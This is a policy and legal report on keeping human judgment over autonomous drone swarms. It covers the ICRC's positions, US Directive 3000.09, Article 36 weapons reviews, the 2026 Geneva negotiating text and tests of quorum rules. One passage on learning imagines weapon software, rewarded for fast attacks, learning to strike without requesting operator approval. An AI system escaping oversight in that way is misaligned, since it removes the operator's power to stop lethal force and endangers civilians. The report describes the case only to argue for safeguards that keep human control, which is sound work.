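A drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. If so, whoever left out the antenna had ruled out any human decision after launch, however long the flight lasted. The argument's step about time is therefore less important than it looks. Even if a swarm circles for an hour and a person has plenty of time to think, their decision has no effect if the drones can't receive it.

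Somebody launched the swarm, so "nobody decided" is too strong if it means that no person made any choice at all. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and carry out an attack. In the ICRC's view, each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, and that person remains accountable for it. So a commander whose swarm hits a truck has made a decision and can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. But she may not have made a decision about that particular truck. If she says afterwards that she would have approved the strike, she is only predicting what she would have done.

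### Three moments of choice

People can settle different things at three moments, and each moment limits what they can do at the next.

| Moment | What people settle | What they can't do later |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which modes exist, where the swarm waits for an answer, which orders it can receive | Add a waiting point or a receiver in flight |
| Mission planning | Which of those modes the swarm may use, and the mission parameters | Change either for a drone they can't contact |
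| Engagement | Whether this attack goes ahead, if the design and the plan left that open | Take back the strike |

Official policy already divides the work in a similar way. The US Department of Defense announced in January 2023 that autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" appropriate levels of human judgment, which gives designers a duty. It placed a separate duty of care on the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) describes five stages of control that Australia set out in 2019. Two, design and testing, belong to the first moment. The other three are strategic guidance, the decision to deploy and the decision to employ the weapon. They include choosing targeting permissions and operating parameters.

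The case for settling the place of human judgment before deployment is strongest for design decisions. If the software has no state in which the drones hold their fire and wait, a commander cannot add one by giving an order when the drones are over the target.

It needs qualifying for mission planning, because many weapons can work with or without an operator's consent. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on whether to engage or abort. Turkey's Kargu-2 may have been used without an operator's control, although its manufacturer says that a human operator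 fully performs its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously.

For weapons like these, design limits where the human decision can sit, but the planner chooses among the possible places, so Oktenli is wrong to say that design alone fixes it. The planner can easily skip a confirmation step, but has only limited ways to make up for a missing one. If the swarm has a search-only mode, the commander can keep it in that mode until an operator has looked at the road, and then release it to attack. The operator's judgment then comes closer to the strike, but it still covers the road rather than each attack.

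A rule that exists only in orders is also easier to drop than one built into the drones. Tired staff at headquarters can cancel "always ask the operator" with one message, perhaps when asking is most inconvenient. A reviewer should therefore note beside each human decision whether the software enforces it or whether it depends on procedure.

In a report with the ICRC, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) writes that autonomy doesn't remove people from decisions on force, but can put more distance in time, space and understanding between their decisions and the consequences. If a swarm is designed without a point where it waits for a human decision, the distance in time is at least as long as the flight.

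### Swarms that change their command model

The place of human judgment must be settled before deployment even if a swarm can reorganize itself in flight. Scharre holds that the best swarm would adapt its command model to circumstances, perhaps using bandwidth when it had some and deciding locally when it didn't.

A swarm can only change to a decision-making model that its software contains or can produce, and some rule has to trigger the change. Engineers write that rule before launch. If they write "ask the operator when there is bandwidth, otherwise decide locally", they have settled the place of human judgment in both cases, and they have also let an enemy force the swarm to decide locally by jamming its link to the operator.

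The objection is much weaker if the designer separates coordination from authorization. The drones can follow a leader over open ground, assign tasks by auction over a town and flock when the radios fail, while the condition for releasing a weapon stays the same.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a way to build such a condition. A mechanism outside the AI system checks each proposed action at the moment the system would take it. Before a high-stakes action, the system must hold for a limited time and abort if no authorization arrives. Collecting more sensor data might need no approval, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit consent. The operator sees only four outcomes: act, hand the matter to a human, hold or abort.

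With this mechanism, the amount of human involvement varies in flight, target by target. Before deployment, people settle when the swarm must request a human decision, but they leave the decision itself open. This is a better version of Oktenli's claim than the one in his earlier article.

The mechanism's weak point is its information about what is at stake. If it relies on the drones to report a clinic next to the target and all of them miss it, it will put the strike in the wrong category. Oktenli would have the system turn to a human when trust in its inputs drops, but trust won't drop if five drones confidently make the same mistake. Planners can load a map of known clinics, but it won't show moving vehicles such as a bus. The safer design treats every release of a weapon as high-stakes and reserves the lower-stakes categories for moving and looking. The swarm must then forgo any attack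 for which it can't get a human's answer in time.

### Updates and learning

Armed forces increasingly expect to change a weapon's software between missions. The Pentagon's "Accelerated Mission Software" instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, sets procedures for doing this quickly and with the help of AI. This might suggest that "design time" no longer exists, because the design is never finished.

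The question of who decides must be settled before each mission, even if frequent updates mean the answer won't hold for long, because each mission flies with a particular version that either waits for an operator or doesn't. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under the new instruction, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which AI models and versions they used. This approval covers only the code, so an engineer who approves a change to the confirmation step has not approved any strike.

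Updates can also leave drones in the same swarm running different software, a problem that a single aircraft doesn't have. Suppose an update adds a confirmation step, but only three of the five drones receive it before take-off because the other two are charging in another tent. The commander believes that every drone will wait for confirmation before attacking, but the two without the update may attack while the operator is still looking at the picture. A simple remedy is for the drones to compare software versions before launch and block armed flight if they differ.

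AI systems that keep learning after deployment are a harder case. Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop. Homeland Security News Wire warns that if a system keeps updating, its certification may become unreliable once it meets conditions that nobody tested. An enemy can also deliberately feed it misleading data.

In the running example with independent errors, the three-of-five rule produces about 1.1 false engagements. If the drones learned something misleading and each one's rate of mistakes about civilian objects rose from 5% to 10%, the total would rise to about 8.5, even though nobody had changed the quorum or the threshold. The figure the commander accepted along with the rule would no longer be correct.

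Learning can do worse damage if it reaches the confirmation step. For example, if software is rewarded for fast attacks and its operator has approved 300 requests about armoured vehicles in a row, it could learn to attack such vehicles without requesting approval. A designer can prevent this by limiting learning to recognition and navigation and keeping the weapons lock in a separate part that learning can't change. The lock keeps a person in place to catch some of the errors, though it doesn't lower the error rates.

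The ICRC goes further and considers a weapon probably indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if learning can change how it applies force after an attack has begun. It has similar doubts about complex swarms with emergent behaviour. Its conclusion seems right for learning that affects the choice of targets, because a commander can't direct a weapon whose criteria for selecting targets may change during the attack. But it seems too broad for a swarm whose emergent behaviour is confined to movement, if every drone has a fixed lock and fixed limits.

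### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

Proportionality depends on who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve, and both can change between launch and impact. Some lawyers conclude that no earlier decision can settle whether an attack is proportionate. *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) argues that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law obliges those who use force to exercise discretion.

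Soldiers, like drone swarms, act on judgments that other people made earlier. A gunner who fires on a commander's order doesn't reassess whether the attack is proportionate, and the law expects him to refuse only a manifestly unlawful order. But he can still stop if he sees children run into the yard. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) strongly emphasizes this ability. The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but doesn't require it, so a person may hold back even when an attack would be legal. Instructions written in advance can allow for mercy only in situations that their writer thought of.

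Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology takes the opposite view, arguing that armed forces can permissibly deploy weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time.

The ICRC's position lies between these. It asks commanders, when they activate a weapon, to judge every strike it could make throughout the area and period of its operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is stricter than asking whether the operation is acceptable on average. Suppose a truck might stop at any of 30 lay-bys along a road, 29 among empty fields and one beside a clinic. The average risk to civilians is low, but the operation fails the ICRC's test unless the commander excludes the lay-by beside the clinic from the permitted area. She can't exclude buses this way because they move, so on a road with buses the test may be impossible to pass.

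The military advantage of some strikes is easier to judge ahead of time. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons sent against radars as part of an attack on an enemy's air defences. The commander may then assess the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are not part of a larger attack, as with trucks that happen to come down a road, she has to weigh the advantage of each one separately, without knowing which truck will be hit.

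The place of human judgment must be settled before deployment, even though the judgment itself often cannot be made adequately that early. If judging proportionality on a busy road requires a person to look at the last moment, the drones must be able to show that person the scene, wait for a decision and obey a refusal. Only people who work on the swarm before it flies can give it those abilities.

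### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an *advance control directive* to make early judgments more careful where people can't intervene later. In it, a commander records binding instructions for an autonomous system before its use, to cover the period when nobody can reach the system or keep up with it. She models the proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

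The document would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may perform, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would divide responsibility for the system's behaviour between the manufacturer and the commander. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged craft and the records the system must keep.

Before signing, the commander works through simulations with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experienced operators. They slow the simulation down for a system that normally acts too fast to follow, and speed it up for one that does almost nothing for days. For a swarm, they break its decisions into parts, run it against many different risks and study how much the results vary. The decision to sign is then based on hours of deliberation that no operator would have time for during an attack.

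Devitt makes a useful comparison with medicine, where a patient's consent carries little weight if the doctors left out important facts. The same should apply to a commander's authorization. A commander who has seen only successful simulations has not really authorized an operation that goes badly.

A directive could settle questions that current policy leaves open. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one. A directive could say that the approval lapses if the formation has broken up, or that it covers tanks of the same type within two kilometres of the last sighting. Either way, a named person would have considered the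 question and decided. Devitt also wants commanders to answer for a system's failures to act, such as when an uncrewed vessel passes a stranded boat.

Devitt's own account of the medical evidence on care directives is discouraging. Directives have helped some groups, including dementia patients, but there is plenty of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and it is hard to discuss the real possibilities in enough depth. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine can't revise its instructions or depart from them. But a swarm out of contact would have to follow those instructions even when they don't fit the scene, without anyone to interpret them as a doctor, and often a relative, does at a patient's bedside.

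A directive also depends on the drones to recognize the situations it describes. An order not to attack if civilians are present doesn't protect civilians the cameras miss. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that is 95% confident it has detected a truck when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels. A directive can't add a mode the software lacks, so an instruction to wait for the operator has no effect if the software can't wait. The ICRC maintains that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch.

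Directives are therefore most convincing where little can change and few civilians are present. Devitt's less controversial examples include rescue robots in a mine and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She presents directives as a method to develop, not a finished legal instrument, and Australia has not adopted them. Even so, an army that had to write a directive for every mode of its swarm would at least find out which modes no one was willing to sign for.

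### Two strikes

Suppose two five-drone swarms each find a supply truck at 14:05, on similar roads. In both swarms, four drones score the truck above the threshold. At 14:07, one drone from each swarm destroys its truck and harms nobody else, and the videos of the two strikes look almost identical.

One swarm was built to wait for human confirmation before attacking. It sent a picture to a lieutenant, who looked at the road for eleven seconds, saw nothing behind the truck and approved the attack. That evening she could say what she had seen and what would have made her refuse.

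The other swarm was built without a confirmation step or any way to receive an order to stop. A captain had set its area, target type and time limit that morning. At 14:05 he too saw an empty road, on the same kind of screen, and agreed with the strike. But if a bus had pulled up at 14:06, he could not have stopped the strike. When his colonel asks who decided to hit the truck, the captain can truthfully say only that he approved attacks on trucks that morning, because nobody decided to hit this one.

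## Reviewing the rule under law and policy

The captain's answer doesn't show that anyone broke the law. No treaty in force expressly requires a person to judge each target, so the decision to put his swarm into service without a confirmation step was one for the state's weapons review. That review is often the last chance for someone outside the design team to insist on such a step while engineers can still build it.

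### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty covers weapons that a state buys ready-made, because a weapon is new if that state has not used it before. The article prescribes no procedure, doesn't oblige the state to publish the result, and gives no outside body the power to check it.

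More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not, although Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of new US weapons since 1974. Companies have no duty under Article 36, so a manufacturer's assurance that its swarm is "Article 36 compliant" can't replace the buyer's own review.

A composition rule matters to the review because it affects what the weapon will do in particular circumstances. Reviewers assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. Singapore attributed this standard to the ICRC's legal commentaries during talks in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Any army that buys a swarm today expects an enemy to jam it, so what the swarm does after it loses its link is part of its expected use, and a reviewer can't set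 it aside as a malfunction.

The law sets no maximum error rate. In the running example with shared readings, slightly more than half of the objects that pass the three-of-five rule are civilian. A commander who let the swarm attack on that vote alone could hardly claim to be directing attacks only at military objectives. In an area with almost no civilian objects, the same rule might be acceptable. A useful review therefore approves a mode for stated circumstances rather than approving the swarm for every use.

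Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal character, and singling out the person or object to attack. The drones' cameras help with the first task and a quorum helps with the second. Neither establishes whether the truck is doing protected medical work. Sari also argues that the duty applies to the specific object selected, so a judgment made that morning about trucks in general would not fully satisfy it.

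People do some of this work before launch. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* lists such tasks as choosing the criteria for a class of targets, building the profile that the software will match, and setting the confidence that a match must reach. Setting the quorum belongs on the same list, because it helps determine what counts as a verified target. The reviewer should therefore know who set the quorum and whether a lawyer saw the figure.

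### One weapon or many

A review of a single drone does not show how five of them will behave together, though a state that has done one may see no need for another. In the running example, five drones attack far more civilian objects than one drone does under the any-one rule, and far fewer under the three-of-five rule.

Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Each drone can count as a weapon, and the way the drones act together can count as a method, so both need a review. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to settle whether the swarm is one weapon or five.

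Older munitions offer a precedent. CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, describes missiles that release several guided submunitions over a group of targets that people have chosen. Each submunition then picks its own target within the group. A reviewer who examined only one submunition would miss the most important safeguard, which is where people aim the missile, just as a reviewer who examined only one drone would miss the composition rule.

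Diplomats have also allowed for a system made of several weapons. A provisional definition from 2024, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covers a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components". In September 2026, negotiators discussed describing these as components that "operate together". South Africa supported the phrase because it would cover functions that a broader set of systems performs, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that approach, drones from two manufacturers and control software from a third could form one system.

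An army can add software such as Nemyx to drones it already owns, but a review of the drones done before the installation doesn't cover the swarm. The new approval should also state the minimum and maximum number of drones in the swarm, because the same rule works differently in a larger group.

### When a change calls for a new review

Article 36 doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. The ICRC's test, whether the modification alters the weapon's function or effects, is a sensible starting point. The table applies it to the five drones, assuming independent errors. The answers in the last column are suggestions, because no treaty provides them.

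| Change | Effect over 1,000 objects | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum falls from three to two | False engagements rise from 1.1 to 22 | Yes |
| Quorum rises from three to four | False engagements fall from 1.1 to 0.03, and missed targets rise from 0.09 to 0.8 | Usually not |
| Four more drones join, and the quorum stays at three | False engagements rise from 1.1 to 8.3 | Yes |
| Fallback changes from "return" to "select new targets" | The swarm can attack objects that nobody has judged | Yes |
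| New recognition model with the same average error rates | Shared mistakes may have become more common | Yes, unless tests rule this out |

The third change is the easiest to overlook because nobody edits the rule, but a swarm of nine drones is more likely than a smaller one to contain three that are mistaken. The fourth change might be a single line of code, so the size of a software update is a poor guide to its legal importance.

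A legal reviewer can approve a range of settings, because reviewing every adjustment would be unworkable for an army that updates its software each week. The range might be five drones, a quorum of at least three and a threshold of at least 0.80. Commanders may then choose any setting within that range, and the software should not arm the drones under any other setting.

### The US directive

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically (annotated copy in Scharre, 2023). It is an internal order, so it binds the Defense Department but not allied armies.

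This report describes the January 2023 version of the rule. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still uses its categories. But the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy and new software rules during 2026, so anyone reviewing a swarm in December 2026 should check the department's official list of directives for later changes.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't fix a level. US officials have explained that "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the phrase doesn't mean manual control. People can also exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A design in which an operator confirms every strike beforehand could therefore meet the standard, and so could one in which a commander sets a well-chosen area and a time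 limit. This flexibility makes the standard hard to fail. A reviewer can make it more useful by asking what level of judgment people exercise in each mode and why that level is appropriate.

The provision on degraded or lost communications is more definite. It bars a weapon from engaging targets or target groups that an authorized operator had not already selected, but it covers only semi-autonomous weapons carried by or integrated with uncrewed platforms. A swarm that loses contact can comply if it continues towards a confirmed truck, but not if it starts looking for other trucks.

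This doesn't ban the second swarm, but its fallback makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive, and such weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. So a mode that operators may never see in training can determine which officials must approve the whole swarm. If a manufacturer calls its product semi-autonomous, the reviewer should first look at what the product does without a link.

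The directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from the operator. A swarm that has lost its link to the operator can't get that input, so it must stop.

The directive calls for a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. A lower quorum arguably changes the algorithm. Whether that change is substantial is open to argument, but a figure like the twentyfold rise in the table could settle the question.

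### The text adopted in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. The report contains "elements" for a possible future instrument and creates no new legal duties.

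The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which is the source for the exact wording (UNODA, 2026). The delegates' remarks come from transcripts that the UN produces with automatic speech recognition and does not treat as official records.

Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Shortly before adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole description. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a swarm from paragraph 25 merely by pointing out that operators normally confirm each attack.

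Paragraph 36 deals with control and human judgment. The Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) statement of 1 September sets out the measures in the draft as it then stood:

- A responsible chain of command assesses whether an attack meets legal obligations.
- People restrict the scale of the operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements.
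- Only a person can change the target and mission parameters.
- People can deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

These fit a swarm well, but the text changed over the following days. Turkey, speaking just before adoption, still referred to a paragraph 36(d) and understood it to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorized. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, France said the report was missing, among other things, limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. A reviewer who wants to rely on that safeguard should check how much of it survived.

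Paragraph 37 concerns legal reviews. Turkey stated for the record that each state is to conduct them under its own obligations, and that it does not accept such provisions as settled customary law. Turkey's position matters because some lawyers argue that even states outside the protocol must review their weapons, since they couldn't otherwise know whether they were using unlawful ones.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiating draft of 18 December, shows how much the group later removed or left open.

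| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Modified weapons | Review any change with a significant impact on targeting functions or expected effects | Left for later work |
| Design and development | Take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
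| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | Refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't comply | Paragraph removed |

The first two deletions matter most for composition rules. The December wording on modified weapons would have covered lowering a quorum from three to two. After the adoption, the United States and France both said that work on the review of modifications was unfinished. The references to design would have pointed reviewers to the stage when engineers decide whether the swarm can wait for an answer. Article 36 still covers development for the states it binds, so these deletions weaken the shared text more than they weaken existing law.

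### A specific group of targets

Paragraph 25 makes an exception when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". An earlier sentence in the same paragraph covers attacks where people set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics. This distinction could easily have become a loophole, since "all military trucks on the north road" could be read as a specific group.

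Under the chair's recorded reading, a specific group is one that people have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system determines which objects to attack is not a specific group, so specifying one doesn't take the system outside the characterization.

If an operator sees twelve army trucks parked in a quarry and orders the swarm to attack them, the operator has chosen the group, and the drones may divide the trucks among themselves. If the operator instead orders attacks on "army trucks within two kilometres of the quarry", the swarm chooses the targets, even if it finds the same twelve trucks and videos of the two attacks would look alike.

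Norway offered a similar test while the wording was still under discussion. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway described a group whose members share an identity because they are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not qualify. By this test, the trucks in the quarry may stop being a specific group once they drive off in different directions.

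Brazil and Norway argued that the exception should require people to have considered the circumstances of the engagement as well as chosen the target. Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target, and China pointed out that operators of passively triggered weapons have never known the exact moment of engagement. Singapore suggested taking account of the *anticipated* circumstances. This seems the most workable version, because an operator who can't know who will be in the quarry in five minutes can still be expected to ask who is likely to be there.

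The capability test and the exception can lead to different classifications of a swarm with several modes. While the link holds, the swarm attacks only the trucks that the operator has identified, but it can choose others if the link fails. The chair's emphasis on what a system can do suggests that a reviewer should classify the swarm by the mode that gives it the most freedom to choose targets. Otherwise, a manufacturer could keep almost any swarm outside the text by adding one mode with a named target.

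### How much control the law requires

The sharpest dispute in Geneva was about whether the text implied that someone must control the weapon continuously. Partly for this reason, the group changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel argued that the older phrase could lead readers to assume ongoing control, and that people can also exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, and decisions about planning and activation. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

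Turkey stated explicitly that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not imply "constant direct human control" at every phase of use. Singapore argued on practical grounds that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This argument is convincing for missile defence, but it does much less to justify removing the operator from a swarm that circles above a road for an hour.

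The ICRC's position is closer to Turkey's than it might appear from the public argument. Its delegate said, in the United Nations transcript, that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A reviewer can test this. For example, if nobody can estimate how many civilian objects a swarm will attack after it loses two members, its users can't anticipate its effects in that mode.

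States disagree more deeply about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC considers all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details may vary. Canada replied that they are neither existing nor cumulative obligations and that states should choose among them according to context. The ICRC's view would rule out a swarm without a link that has a boundary and a time limit but no way of deactivating itself, while Canada's might allow it. The ICRC has the better argument for swarms because each limit covers a different risk, and a boundary, for example, doesn't stop five drones from attacking the same truck beside a bus.

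The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two further rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It contrasts these objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC argues elsewhere that such changes depend on context that a general target profile captures badly. Under the second rule, a swarm could look for tanks by itself but not for ordinary lorries that an army has borrowed.

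Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions. It says the final text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it also accepted the result as a solid basis for a treaty.

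According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

The United States praised the adopted paragraphs on control and human judgment as critical advances and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. This was consistent with its position in 2025, when it objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a legal requirement, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. It preferred to spell out existing duties and the specific measures that help states meet them. Russia went further, arguing that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms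 of human control.

The American preference for specific measures over a single phrase has some merit for reviewers, who can measure a twenty-second window but not "meaningful control". The case for it is much weaker if the same negotiations also remove specific requirements, such as traceability.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 were a majority of its members, but decisions under the convention need consensus.

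Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

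Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven states that had proposed negotiations, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The reviewer of a swarm that an army wants to buy in 2027 still has to work with existing humanitarian law, Article 36 where it applies, and national policy.

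### Questions for each mode

The reviewer can start from the table of modes and functions and put these questions to every row:

1. What puts the swarm into this mode, and can an enemy cause it?
2. What authorizes an attack, and how does that change as members drop out?
3. Has a person determined the particular target or group, or only a class?
4. How old can that judgment be when the weapon strikes?
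5. Who can still stop the attack?
6. How many false engagements should the commander expect, with shared mistakes included?
7. Who weighs the danger to civilians against the military advantage?
8. Which limits does each drone enforce by itself, and which need a shared count?
9. Which changes would end the approval?

Suppose a party to the protocol wants to buy a swarm of six drones to attack army trucks on a country road. On average, about twelve civilian vehicles use the road during a two-hour mission. The drones have the same error rates as before, and in a fifth of cases they share a single reading.

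While the link holds, at least four drones must agree to an attack, and an operator must then confirm it. If the operator doesn't respond, that counts as refusal. If the link fails, the drones may continue for sixty seconds against a truck the operator has already confirmed. After that, they look for other trucks and attack if a majority of the drones still in contact with each other agrees.

| Question | Link intact | Link lost, first minute | Link lost, afterwards |
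|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Normal operation | Jamming | Jamming for more than a minute |
| 2. Authorization | Four votes and the operator | The operator's earlier confirmation | A majority of members in contact |
| 3. Target | A particular truck | The same truck | A class of vehicle |
| 4. Age of judgment | Seconds | Up to a minute | Up to two hours |
| 5. Power to stop | Operator | Nobody | Nobody |
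| 6. False engagements in 100 missions | 2.4 | Only those the operator has already approved | 12 with six drones in contact, 19 with three, 60 with one |
| 7. Proportionality | Operator, with the commander's instructions | Operator, before the link failed | Commander, before launch |
| 8. Limits | Each drone checks area and time | Each drone also checks the sixty seconds | Area and time hold; a cap on engagements needs a shared count |

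The figures in the sixth row assume that each mode lasts for the whole mission, that the drones have enough weapons, and that the operator catches eight of every ten mistaken requests. They also depend on error rates that only trials can establish.

The first mode could pass review if the operator sees the surroundings as well as the truck. The second is less clear-cut, because there is about a 10% chance that a civilian vehicle has come by within the minute, and nobody can call off the strike. A reviewer might approve the second mode for trucks parked well away from the road and shorten the time limit elsewhere.

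The third mode should fail review for this road. Shrinking the box would not keep moving civilian vehicles out of it, so the mode doesn't meet the ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful. A state that rejects that standard still has to explain why it would accept five times as many false engagements as it would with an operator, and 25 times as many if only one drone survives. The simplest remedy is to make the drones return after the first minute.

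Removing the third mode could also make the swarm semi-autonomous under the US directive and bring it into compliance with the provision on lost communications. In the terms used in Geneva, people would then have determined each target. The approval should lapse if anyone lowers the quorum, adds drones, extends the sixty seconds or installs a new recognition model without testing for shared mistakes.

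The manufacturer might offer to disable the third mode in a settings menu instead of removing it. The swarm would still be capable of choosing its own targets, so the reviewer should ask who can switch the mode back on.

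## Testing the rule and tracing responsibility after a strike

A manufacturer may agree to remove a mode of operation and still deliver drones that contain it. The reviewer approves a written rule, but the drones run software that people write, install and configure, often after the review. Testers can check almost completely whether that software applies the rule. They can also measure how often the drones misjudge what they see, but only down to a certain error rate, and the rate claimed for a swarm can easily be far lower than that.

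### Checking the software against the approved rule

The six-drone swarm from the review needs four yes votes and an operator's confirmation to attack. With its third mode removed, once the swarm loses the link it has sixty seconds to finish a confirmed attack, and then it returns.

Testers can check the vote count on a bench by feeding invented scores to the drones' real onboard computers. Each of the six drones can vote yes, vote no or send nothing, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The operator can approve, refuse or stay silent, which brings the total to 2,187 cases. Running one case a second takes less than forty minutes. The software should permit an attack in exactly 73 cases. Testers need to check those 73 as carefully as the rest, because software that never permitted an attack would pass all the others.

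Mistakes are more likely to hide in the timing, when something changes halfway through a decision.

| Situation | What the testers do | What the swarm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Link fails during a vote | Cut the link after three yes votes, then let a fourth drone vote yes | Return, since nobody has confirmed |
| Link flickers | Confirm an attack, then restore the link for one second in every fifty | Give up sixty seconds after the first break, unless the operator confirms again |
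| Member lost | Let a drone vote yes, then switch it off | Drop its vote when the vote expires |
| Swarm splits | Separate the drones into two groups of three | Request no attack |
| Findings conflict | Let four drones vote yes while another reports people beside the truck | Show the operator the report |
| Sensors deceived | Show a decoy to one drone, then to four | Make no request the first time, and request confirmation the second time |
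| Refusal comes late | Confirm an attack, then refuse it just before the link fails | Call off every drone that received the refusal |

Testing with a flickering link reveals a gap in the approved rule, which doesn't specify whether the sixty seconds restart each time contact returns. If they do, a drone could pursue a truck for ten minutes on one old approval. In the decoy test, when four drones are deceived, the swarm sends a request to attack a decoy even though it has followed its rule correctly.

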